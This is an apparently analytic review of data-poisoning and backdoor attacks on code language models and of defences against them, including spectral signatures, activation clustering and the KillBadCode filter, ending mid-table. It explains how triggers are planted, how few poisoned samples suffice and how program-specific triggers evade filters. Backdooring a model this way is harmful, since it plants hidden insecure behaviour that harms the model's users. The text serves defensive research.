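# Adaptive data-poisoning attacks on code language models and why defences fail against them

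## How code models are poisoned and what a defence has to do

Code language models read or write source code. Some complete a programmer's half-typed line or write whole functions, as GitHub Copilot and Cursor do. Others judge existing code, for example by labelling a function as defective or sound. All of them learn from very large collections of code, much of it from strangers. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants samples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wishes. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the machines that train it.

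Training does not by itself protect a code model from poisoned data. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, describes a code model as a function f with adjustable weights. Training searches for the weights that minimise the average loss L(f(x), y) over all samples, where x is a sample's input, y is its output, and L grows as f(x) gets further from y. The average has no term for who wrote a sample or why, so if enough samples pair a certain kind of input with a certain output, learning the pairing lowers the loss even if an attacker wrote those samples.

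### How outside code gets in

Public repositories are the easiest way for attackers to get poisoned code into training data. Developers of completion models typically pick popular GitHub projects, judging popularity by stars. Any account holder can award stars, so dishonest ones can inflate the count. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *You Autocomplete Me* that about 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories in a GitHub archive of that year. A good reputation does not guarantee safe code either, because the owner of a project already in the corpus can change its files at any time.

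Attackers can also target fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) list malicious data curators and compromised data sources among the possible threats in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. Outside contractors also supply fine-tuning data, but there has been less research on how easily an attacker could work through them than on the poisoning of public web pages. User feedback is another route, which *FDI* (2024) explores for code generation systems.

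### Backdoors and trigger-free poisoning

Suppose a prankster wants a code completion model to write greetings in French whenever a file contains a certain odd variable name. The prankster contributes programs that have French greetings when the name is present and English ones otherwise. A model that learns from these files will write English greetings for nearly everyone and French ones where the name appears. The name is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the planted behaviour. The French greeting is the target, the output the attacker wants. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

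The prankster could also leave out the odd name and contribute many ordinary programs with French greetings. This is trigger-free poisoning, where the effect appears in ordinary contexts, so any user who asks for a greeting may get a French one. The same method becomes harmful if the programs contain an insecure way of handling passwords instead of a French greeting.

Backdoors and trigger-free poisoning leave a defender different things to look for. A backdoor survives ordinary testing because the testers do not know the trigger, but it needs a feature that recurs across the poisoned samples, and a filter may be able to find that feature. In code, the feature is often a renamed variable or function, or a piece of dead code (statements that never run or never affect the result), and the program still works with it in place. Trigger-free poisoning adds no such feature to the data, but someone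 who asks the trained model the right ordinary question may see the damage at once.

Researchers use the terms "trigger" and "poisoning attack" inconsistently. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for any place in a program where the programmer faces a security choice, and other authors use "poisoning attack" only for attacks without a trigger.

They gave the first demonstration on code completion, at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Their basic attack was trigger-free, meaning that it added nothing to the user's code. It aimed to make the completer recommend an insecure option wherever a programmer had to choose one. They trained two completers on poisoned data, one built on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, a Microsoft design. The GPT-2 model never ranked a particular weak encryption mode first before the attack, but did so in every test file afterwards. The same attack never made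 the Pythia model rank that mode first, but an attack on the choice of a network security protocol succeeded in about 40% of cases. A variant confined the insecure recommendations, imperfectly, to the files of one chosen project. In that variant, the features that identify the project serve as the trigger, although the project's own programmers put them there.

The result that should worry defenders most is that poisoning barely changed the model's accuracy. The clean GPT-2 completer had the right answer among its first five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the versions trained on poisoned data scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. A developer who checked only general quality would have shipped the poisoned models. The defences available at the time helped little because they discarded much of the legitimate code and kept many of the poisoned files.

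### Labels and programs

How hard poisoned samples are to find depends on what the model produces. Chen and colleagues divide the field into code understanding and code generation. In defect detection, an example of code understanding, the model receives a function and labels it "defective" or "non-defective". An attacker wants faulty functions to pass as sound, so the target is the label "non-defective", and a poisoned sample is a function that contains a trigger and carries that label. Because there are only two labels, the defender can list every possible target in advance.

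In code generation, the attacker's target output is itself a piece of code. The defender does not know which code it is, and the attacker can write it in different ways. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that the same vulnerable logic can appear under different variable names and file names, while harmless boilerplate often repeats almost word for word. Whether code repeats is therefore weak evidence of whether it is poisoned. A defence's good result on defect detection should not give much confidence that it will work on a model that writes code.

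### Where a defence can stand

A defender can act at four points between the raw data and the user's screen, and usually has access to only some of them.

Whoever owns the dataset can filter out suspicious samples before training. With many filters, however, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data, uses that model's behaviour to pick out the poisoned samples, deletes them and trains again. The extra training run takes little compute for a research model but a great deal for a commercial one.

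During training, the defender can change the procedure, for example by limiting how much rare features can influence the weights. The aim is to make the poison ineffective without finding it.

Once the model exists, a defender can scan it for planted behaviour or try to repair it. Repair usually means more training on trusted code, or pruning, which removes internal units that contribute little on clean inputs. A customer can often only scan. Yan and colleagues design for a defender who can send prompts to a model and read its answers but cannot see the weights or the training data. This defender has to specify in advance which kinds of vulnerability to look for and supply ordinary prompts that would bring them out.

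Once a model is in use, a defence can check its input or its output. An input check looks for a trigger in the code given to the model and may remove it. An output check examines the code the model writes. An input check cannot detect trigger-free poisoning, because the input is an ordinary request with no trigger in it.

Most of these defences rely on clean reference data, meaning samples or prompts that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Sun and colleagues assume only a few clean snippets in the right programming language, while other methods need a trusted dataset large and varied enough to retrain on. A defender who could verify the whole corpus would have no poisoning problem, so the size of the trusted sample is one indication of how realistic a defence is.

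### Counting hits and false alarms

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a defence detects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. For a scanner, recall and the false positive rate are calculated over models instead of samples. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model produces the target. A fair evaluation also measures the model's performance on ordinary tasks, because a defence can remove the backdoor by ruining the model.

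An attack's success rate should be compared with the rate for a clean model. In the defect-detection experiments of Sun and colleagues, a model with a backdoor gave the target label, non-defective, on 99.24% of inputs that contained the trigger. After their filter had cleaned the training data, the figure was 33.53%. A model trained without poison scored 30.82%, because it labels many functions non-defective, some correctly and some not, so little of the backdoor's effect remained after filtering. Code completion needs the same comparison. The clean GPT-2 completer of Schuster and colleagues already had the weak encryption mode among its first five suggestions in every test, so only the mode's rise to first place showed that the attack had worked.

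The false positive rate misleads in a different way, because it hides how rare poison is. Take a dataset of 20,000 samples with 1% poisoned, and a filter with full recall and a false positive rate of 8%. There are 200 poisoned samples, and the filter finds them all. There are 19,800 clean ones, and it discards 8% of those, which is 1,584. Of the 1,784 samples it removes, about 11% are poisoned. This last figure is the precision. With poisoning rate p, recall r and false positive rate f,

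precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The example is not a caricature. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set, one of which held 21,854 samples, and report an average recall of 100% and an average false positive rate of 8.30% across 20 combinations of task and attack. By the standards of the field that is a strong result. With the same 20,000 samples, full recall and 8% false positive rate, precision falls away as poison gets rarer:

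| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,520 | 40% |
| 1% | 200 | 1,584 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,598 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1,600 | 0.1% |

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged samples. If the developer deletes them, losing 8% of the clean code may be acceptable, and Sun and colleagues measured almost no loss in the model's performance on clean inputs. If a person has to read every flagged sample, or if a flag gets a contributor banned, a precision of 11% is poor and 0.1% is useless. The case for deletion also depends on the false alarms being spread fairly evenly, because a filter that removes most of the code in one unusual style does more harm than one that removes the same amount across all styles.

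### Why the percentage is the wrong measure of threat

Researchers have usually described an attacker's strength as the share of the training data that is poisoned. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, treat 5% as the ceiling for a practical attack and criticise earlier experiments that went as high as 20%. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data. For example, poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) would mean inserting 260 million tokens unnoticed.

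Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that implication and found it wrong for the behaviour they studied. They trained general language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which gave 72 models. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model and is lower for more natural text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50.

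The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, yet the outcome was much the same. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests, the success rate for a given number of poisoned samples barely changed as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

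Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and none of these experiments tried to make a model write insecure code. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples. They also did not put their pretrained models through the later training that commercial developers apply. In a side experiment on a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the figure of 250 applies to code models, but adding clean data probably dilutes poison in their training sets much less than the percentages suggest, too.

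A defender therefore needs to know how many poisoned samples remain after filtering, which recall alone doesn't show. On the figures for the gibberish attack, a filter with 60% recall would cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, too few for the attack to work, but an attacker who planted 625 would still have 250 left. Percentages are useful only for showing how much clean data a filter discards. If the filter wrongly flagged 8% of a 260-billion-token corpus, the developer would throw away about 21 billion clean tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones.

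### The claim under examination

In a November 2024 review of 79 papers on attacks against code language models and defences for them, Yang and colleagues listed poisoning first among the open problems. They wrote that existing defences are "easily circumvented by newly developed adaptive attacks", and that a reliable defence would need a strict definition and systematic account of the patterns that poisoning attacks follow.

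The sentence could mean that defences fail against unseen attacks, which they were not designed for or tested on and which may evade them only by chance. It could also mean that defences fail against adaptive attacks in the strict sense, where the attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. The survey's wording suggests the strict sense, but its evidence is looser. Its table of countermeasures grades them on robustness to "unseen" attacks. For static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, the survey cites two papers that introduced new attacks and got them past such tools. That alone does not establish that the attacks were designed to evade those tools.

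A defence that fails against an unseen attack also fails against an informed attacker, who can simply use that attack. But a defence that catches every published attack may still fail against the first person who reads its source code, so testing against an informed attacker needs its own methods. The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, a precise account of known patterns, is better suited to unseen attacks than to informed attackers. It should help a filter recognise new variants of known attacks, but an attacker who has read the same account knows which patterns to avoid.

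## Looking for poison in a model's internal representations

The first filters that researchers tried on poisoned code came from image recognition. A backdoored model gives a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label, but it bases the label on the trigger in the poisoned sample and on the features that normally go with the label in the clean one. The model computes the label from a representation, which is the vector of internal activations that an input produces, so the two samples' representations should differ. A defender who can't tell poisoned programs from clean ones by reading them may still be able to do so by comparing their representations.

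Two filters from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, are based on this idea. Many later papers on code poisoning use one or both as baselines.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which poisoned samples stick out. The defender goes through these steps, repeating the middle three for each label:

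1. Train a model on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample with the label through the model and record its representation rᵢ, usually from one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the mean representation r̄ from each and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction along which the representations vary most, and score each sample by its squared projection on it: sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
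5. Delete the samples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times that number.

The method works only if the poison lies along the direction of greatest variation, and a short calculation shows when it does. Suppose that a fraction e of the samples is poisoned and that the trigger shifts their mean representation by a vector D. The mean of the whole set then moves by eD. Measured from this new mean, the clean samples centre on −eD and the poisoned ones on (1 − e)D. The covariance matrix, which records how much the representations vary in every direction, therefore gains

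(1 − e)e²DDᵀ + e(1 − e)²DDᵀ = e(1 − e)DDᵀ.

Along the shift itself, the variance grows by e(1 − e)|D|².

Suppose the trigger shifts each poisoned sample's representation by a distance of 10. Without the poison, the representations have a variance of 1 along the shift, and their largest variance is 4, in another direction that reflects, say, program length. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the variance along the shift is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 1.99. This is still below 4, so the filter deletes programs of unusual length and misses the poison. At 5%, the same shift per sample gives a variance of 5.75, which is now the largest. The poisoned samples then sit about 9.5 from the overall mean along the shift, while the clean ones cluster about 0.5 away on the other side. The variance along the shift first exceeds 4 at a poisoning rate of roughly 3.1%.

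A defender can make the filter work in the 1% case by using more directions. If the filter sums the squared projections onto the top k singular vectors, and the shift comes second, then with k = 2 a poisoned sample scores a little over 100 on average and a clean one about 5. But each extra direction also adds natural variation to the score, and the defender doesn't know how far down the list the shift is.

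Tran and colleagues also prove a formal condition for success. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the clean and the poisoned samples in any direction. If

|D|² ≥ 6σ²/e,

then some threshold on the distance from the mean along v has less than a fraction e of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction e of the poisoned samples below it. In the worked example σ² is 4, so at 5% poisoning the squared shift would have to be at least 480, and it is only 100. The filter can succeed there anyway, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. It has to cover every distribution with those variances, including very awkward ones, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant. The dependence on e is more informative than the constant: at 1% poisoning the requirement rises from 480 to 2,400.

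The method worked well on images. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small coloured mark, to one class at a time. In most trials a single round of deletion removed all the poisoned images or all but a handful, and the retrained model gave triggered images the attacker's label about as rarely as a clean model did. The filter did worst against the weakest backdoors, missing 57 of 250 poisoned images for one that worked on only 74% of triggered images. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't find the poison at all, so detection depended on the learned representation.

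### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups instead of one direction. They too train a model on the suspect data. They take the activations of its last hidden layer, sort them by label, and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. The k-means algorithm then divides the compressed samples zᵢ into two clusters by choosing centres c₁ and c₂ that minimise

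Σ min(|zᵢ − c₁|², |zᵢ − c₂|²).

This always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The test that takes the least compute is to compare their sizes. In these experiments, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test, which also took the most compute, was to train another model without the suspect cluster and use it to label the samples left out. Clean samples mostly get their old label back, whereas poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class the attacker took them from.

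With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of samples correctly. It made no mistakes on film reviews with 10% of one class poisoned, or on road signs with 15% or 33%. These poisoning rates are much higher than the 1% common in later work on code.

Clustering, like spectral signatures, has trouble detecting rare poison. In the worked example, separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones reduces the average squared distance by e(1 − e)|D|², which is 0.99 at 1% poisoning and 4.75 at 5%. Splitting the clean data in half across its widest direction reduces it by about 2.5 if the data follow a bell curve (2/π times the variance of 4). The algorithm chooses the split with the larger reduction, so at 1% it divides the clean data and leaves the poison scattered across both halves.

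### What the two methods found in code

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) applied spectral signatures to code, using models that predicted a function's name from its body. The triggers were pieces of dead code, either identical in every sample ("fixed") or varied according to a small grammar ("grammatical"). Both backdoors worked almost every time, and the filter detected both at high rates. It worked better on code with ten singular vectors than with one, and later studies copied that setting. Filters of this kind worked less well for Schuster and colleagues on code completion, where they were among the defences that discarded so much legitimate code.

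The success against dead-code triggers held up on newer models, at least when poison was plentiful. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, poisoned 5% of 300,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection. They fine-tuned three pretrained code models (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5) either to summarise a function in a sentence or to predict its name. They then had the spectral filter delete as many samples as they had poisoned. On the summarising task, it found about 95% of the poisoned samples, whether the triggers were fixed or grammatical. On the naming task, it found 89% of those with fixed triggers and 75% of those with grammatical ones. Retraining on the remaining data cut the average attack success rate from 100% to between 10% and 12%.

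The filter missed a larger share of the triggers when less of the data was poisoned. With 5% of the data poisoned, one setting of the filter found 87% of the grammatical triggers on the naming task. At 1% it found 12%, and at 0.5% it found none. Fixed triggers on the summarising task were an exception, with 89% still found at 0.5%. The other results fit the covariance calculation well.

Sun and colleagues report much worse figures for both methods, which they ran as baselines for their own filter, which looks for unnatural tokens. They tested CodeBERT on five attacks and four tasks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and code search means finding code that matches a description.

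| Task | Spectral signatures: recall | Spectral signatures: false positive rate | Activation clustering: recall | Activation clustering: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 26% | 13% | 27% | 26% |
| Clone detection | 1% | 3% | 23% | 34% |
| Code search | 7% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Code repair | 1% | 3% | 55% | 31% |

A filter that deletes samples at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. Spectral signatures did better than this only in defect detection, and clustering did clearly better only in code repair. Clustering's average for code repair is misleading, because it caught nearly all the poison from two of the attacks and a third or less from the other three.

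Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to code being discrete, whereas images are continuous. That can't be the whole explanation, since their attacks included the same kinds of dead-code trigger that Yang, Xu and colleagues had caught easily. Poisoned samples were five times rarer in Sun and colleagues' tests, which matters a good deal. The settings may matter too. At 1% poisoning, the usual rule of deleting 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples can't flag more than about 1.5% of the clean ones, yet the false positive rates for spectral signatures go as high as 24%. The comparison must have used a different rule, but the settings are given only in an online repository.

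A similar doubt applies to clustering. Yang, Xu and colleagues found it useless on code even at 5% poisoning: the smaller cluster held between 36% and 48% of all samples, and at most 12% of that cluster was poison. But they had first compressed each sample from nearly 200,000 numbers to three with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. If the shift was not among the top three directions, the compression removed it before the clustering began. The original setting, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, was ten independent components, as they had found principal components less effective. Yang, Xu and colleagues wrongly describe their own setting as the original.

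### Triggers that differ from program to program

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form distinguishable groups in the space of representations. Qi and colleagues questioned this assumption for image classifiers in 2023, but *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* had already reported a problem in 2019. Its test used 800 images in the target class, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters specified which class to examine and let the filter flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it still found no poison.

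*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise reports that poisoned and clean representations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10. But Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison in single-pixel attacks on the same dataset. How well the representations separate therefore seems to depend on the model, the training and the detection method, as well as on the trigger.

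For code, the best-known challenge is an attack by Yang, Xu and colleagues, which breaks the assumption of a common shift. It gives each program its own trigger, chosen to bring the program closer to the clean samples of the target. With 5% of the data poisoned, the spectral filter found 1.4% of the poisoned samples on the summarising task and 30% on the naming task. Averaged over the two tasks, about 85% escaped, a figure that Chen, Sun and colleagues repeat in their review of the field. Filtering and retraining reduced the attack success rate only from 96% to 93% for summaries and from 98% to 77% for names.

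Yang, Xu and colleagues call the triggers "adaptive" because they vary with the program. The attack is not adaptive in the strict sense, because no step computes a spectral score and tries to lower it. The result is evidence that the filter fails against an unseen attack, and an attacker who optimised directly against the filter might do even better.

### Bad settings or a bad assumption

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that researchers had been using poor settings for the filter. They tried 28 settings, combining seven values of k between 1 and 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deletion of 10% or 15% of the data. They tested each setting against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates, using models trained to summarise Python functions from CodeSearchNet. Without a defence, every attack succeeded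 100% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the usual settings (k = 10, deleting 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples) and then with the best ones they found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Grammatical dead code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
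| Different for each program | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues write that tuning helped in six of the nine cases, by an average of 41.67 percentage points. In their figures, the success rate falls in only five cases, and the average fall over all nine is about 28 points, which is still a large gain for changing a few settings.

The bottom row is the surprise. The triggers that had escaped Yang, Xu and colleagues were now the easiest to deal with. The success rates in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Le and colleagues count only the triggered test inputs that the filter lets through, while Yang, Xu and colleagues count all of them. Recall is a fairer comparison, and it follows from other figures in the paper. If a fraction p of the data is poisoned, and a filter with recall r deletes a fraction q of all samples, then the poisoned share of what remains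 is

p(1 − r)/(1 − q).

Le and colleagues poisoned 5% of the samples and deleted 15% of the dataset. They report that 0.33% of the remaining samples were poisoned, which implies a recall of about 94%. Yang, Xu and colleagues measured a recall of 1.4% on the same task. Deleting more samples doesn't explain the difference, since deleting 15% at random would catch only 15% of the poison. The poisoned samples were therefore separable in at least one of the representations.

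The number of singular vectors probably explains much of the reversal. Yang, Xu and colleagues used one to three, and caught dead-code triggers but missed program-specific ones. Le and colleagues used ten at the same poisoning rate and got the opposite result. The choice of representation may also have contributed. CodeT5's representations did better on average against program-specific triggers and CodeBERT's against dead code, although the margins of error were wide.

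The effect of k was clearest when poison was rare. At 1% poisoning, the attack success rate after filtering averaged 98% with one to three vectors and 11% with ten or more. As in the worked example, the shift was present but some way down the list of vectors. At 5% and 10%, filters with fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error. It seems safe to attribute the failures of one-vector filters on rare poison to bad tuning.

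A defender can't just copy the best settings, however, because Le and colleagues picked them after seeing which ones worked against a known attack. Most settings did badly, and the attack's success rate across all of them averaged around 80% at 5% poisoning and around 90% at 10%. No setting was best in every case, so the defender needs some idea of the poisoning rate before choosing k.

Le and colleagues suggest estimating how much of the suspect data is poisoned by testing the model on a held-out part and comparing the result with published scores. Poisoned test samples all have the same summary, which the poisoned model reproduces perfectly, so heavy poisoning inflates the score. With 10% of the data poisoned, the BLEU score (overlap with the reference summaries, from 0 to 100) rose from 17.7 to about 26. At 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5, so the defender would assume that any poison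 was rare and choose a large k. The signal would probably be much weaker if the attacker varied the target summary.

Some of the remaining failures seem to have little to do with tuning or separability. They occur because simple triggers, though easy to detect, are also easy to learn, so a few surviving poisoned samples are enough. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found about the number of poisoned documents. Against fixed triggers at 5% poisoning, the best filter that deleted 15% of the samples left a dataset with 0.17% poison, a recall of about 97%, but the attack still succeeded 28% of the time. In a training set of 250,000 samples, that filter would leave about 360 poisoned ones. The program-specific attack failed with about 700 left. The one case where no setting worked, grammatical triggers at 10%, may have the same cause, since even 97% recall would leave 750 of the 25,000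 poisoned samples.

Across all the settings, Le and colleagues found that success in stopping the attack had a correlation of only 0.31 with recall and 0.76 with the clean share of the remaining data. Measuring the clean share gives researchers a less resource-intensive way to compare filters. A defender with a real dataset cannot compute either measure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

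There is some evidence that the assumption itself fails on code, though less than the 85% figure suggests. Le and colleagues found that the program-specific samples the filter missed differed from those it caught in ordinary properties of the code. At 5% poisoning, the samples missed in CodeBERT's representation averaged 164 tokens, and those caught averaged 126. In CodeT5's representation, the missed samples were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59 for those caught. Natural variation in length and complexity seems to hide some of the poisoned samples, and different ones in each model. Combining representations might therefore help a defender, but this experiment didn't test that.

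Le and colleagues ran a small trial on a newer code model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of its training data poisoned. When they raised k from 10 to 50, the attack success rate halved for program-specific triggers, from 25% to 12.5%, and for grammatical triggers, from 100% to 50%, but stayed at 100% for fixed triggers. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that very few triggered test inputs were left to count, so the results deserve little weight.

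Tuning has also helped less so far with models that write code. The original method compares samples that share a label. Summaries and programs are rarely identical, so they don't form classes, and Yang, Xu and colleagues ranked the whole dataset at once. A whole dataset varies more than a single class, so poisoned samples have to differ more from the rest to stand out. The poisoned samples in the tuning study at least shared one fixed target sentence, but an attacker who wants vulnerable code doesn't need a fixed target. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, code repair was the only task that required the model to write code. The attacker's target there was a single fixed program, and spectral signatures, with whatever settings Sun and colleagues used, found about 1% of the poisoned samples.

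## Looking for tokens that make code unnatural

Sun and colleagues proposed KillBadCode, a filter that searches the text of programs for tokens that fit badly with the code around them. It doesn't use representations, and the defender doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data. On the code-repair task where spectral signatures found about 1% of the poisoned samples, KillBadCode found all of them.

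The idea goes back to a 2012 finding by Hindle and colleagues that human code is very repetitive. Programmers reuse the same loops, checks and calls so often that even a crude statistical model can predict much of what comes next. A trigger usually has nothing to do with the program it sits in, so it should interrupt these patterns and raise the perplexity of the code. For a program of n tokens t₁ … tₙ, perplexity is

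exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy.

Real programs also contain dead code, which might have looked as unnatural as a trigger. Sun and colleagues compared 20 snippets containing dead code written by programmers with 20 containing dead code inserted as a trigger. The programmers' dead code lowered the perplexity score by 0.267 on average, because it suited its context, while the inserted code raised it by 0.150. Across whole snippets, though, the scores of clean and poisoned code overlapped so much that it was hard to find a threshold that separated them, so a filter has to look at individual tokens.

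### Scoring one snippet at a time

ONION, a 2021 defence for ordinary prose, does this by leaving out one word at a time. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity without word i, the word's score is

δᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A high score means the text reads more naturally without the word, and ONION treats words that score above a threshold as triggers. Its designers meant it to clean the input of a trained model, but code-poisoning researchers have also used it to filter training data.

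ONION does badly on code. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, tested it on datasets in which 2% of the samples were poisoned, using five kinds of trigger. It found between 10% and 72% of the poisoned samples, but at most 2.8% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 2% expected from flagging at random. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it flagged between 34% and 86% of the clean samples.

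In one of their examples, two ordinary tokens, the keyword "static" and the name of a number type, had positive scores, so ONION would flag them. Every token of the trigger, a dead-code statement, had a negative score, probably because removing one token from the statement leaves broken code, which is even less natural than the complete statement. A trigger of several tokens can therefore escape a test that removes one token at a time, while the same test flags many slightly unexpected tokens in clean code.

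### Adding up the scores over a dataset

KillBadCode keeps the leave-one-out step but bases its decision on the whole dataset:

1. Train a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small set of clean snippets.
2. Split every suspect snippet into tokens and compute its cross-entropy under this model.
3. Delete each token in turn. If the cross-entropy falls, record the token and the size of the fall.
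4. Add up the falls for identical tokens across all the snippets.
5. Take the ten tokens with the largest sums and discard every sample that contains any of them.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 snippets, and 100 of them contain the same trigger token. The table gives invented figures for that token and two harmless ones.

| Token | Snippets where deleting it helps | Average fall in cross-entropy | Sum |
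|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| "hex" | 20 | 0.90 | 18 |
| "static" | 300 | 0.02 | 6 |

In a single snippet, "hex" looks more than twice as suspicious as the trigger, but the trigger has a much higher sum over the dataset because it is both unexpected and repeated. With only 30 poisoned snippets, the trigger's sum would be 12, which is lower than that of "hex" but probably still in the top ten. If each of the 100 poisoned snippets contained a different trigger token, no trigger would have a sum above about 0.4, and the filter would probably miss them all.

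The example also shows that false alarms occur because the filter always picks ten tokens. If the trigger is a single token, the other nine are harmless, but the filter still removes every clean sample that contains one of them. It would also remove samples from a completely clean dataset.

KillBadCode had perfect recall in the tests with 1% poison. Sun and colleagues give its average false positive rate in these tests as 8.30%, but the rates for the 20 combinations of task and attack average about 6.8%. The variation matters more than the average, because the rate was 0.53% for one single-token trigger in code repair and 23.43% for renamed variables in defect detection. The precision figures reported with these rates are mostly above 90%, which is roughly what a dataset that is half poison would give. With 1% poison, a false positive rate of 3.81% gives a precision of about 21%, but the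 paper reports 96%.

They also replaced the 4-gram model with two much larger ones for defect-detection data poisoned with a single-token trigger. CodeLlama is a large language model for code.

| Model used to measure naturalness | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

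The small 4-gram model does better because it uses only three tokens of context, so its predictions fail at the trigger if the trigger was not in its training data. CodeBERT and CodeLlama can use the rest of the program to interpret the surrounding code, so an odd token has little effect on their predictions. The 4-gram model gave the trigger an average score of 0.0490 and the next most suspicious token 0.0039. CodeBERT gave the trigger 0.0009, about the same as ordinary tokens, and gave its highest score to a harmless token.

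The filter needs little clean reference data. Its performance levelled off at about 2,000 clean snippets, and it still found all the poison in a clone-detection test when those snippets came from a different dataset. The filter is much more sensitive to the tokenizer, the program that splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues replaced CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's in defect detection, average recall fell from 100% to 8.37%. They attribute this to CodeBERT's tokenizer cutting code into larger pieces, which can hide a trigger inside a longer token. A defender with no poisoned samples to test on would have no way to tell that the tokenizer was the wrong one.

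The perfect recall also depends on the choice of attacks. None of the 20 combinations used the program-specific triggers of Yang, Xu and colleagues, which should be hard to detect by summing over identical tokens because they vary from program to program. The filter doesn't cover triggers in comments, and Sun and colleagues didn't test poisoning rates below 1%.

### KillBadCode's own adaptive test

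Sun and colleagues considered an attacker who knows how the filter works. They tried two attacks that use CodeBERT to choose triggers that look natural in context.

| Task | Context-based trigger: recall | Context-based trigger: false positive rate | Low-perplexity trigger: recall | Low-perplexity trigger: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
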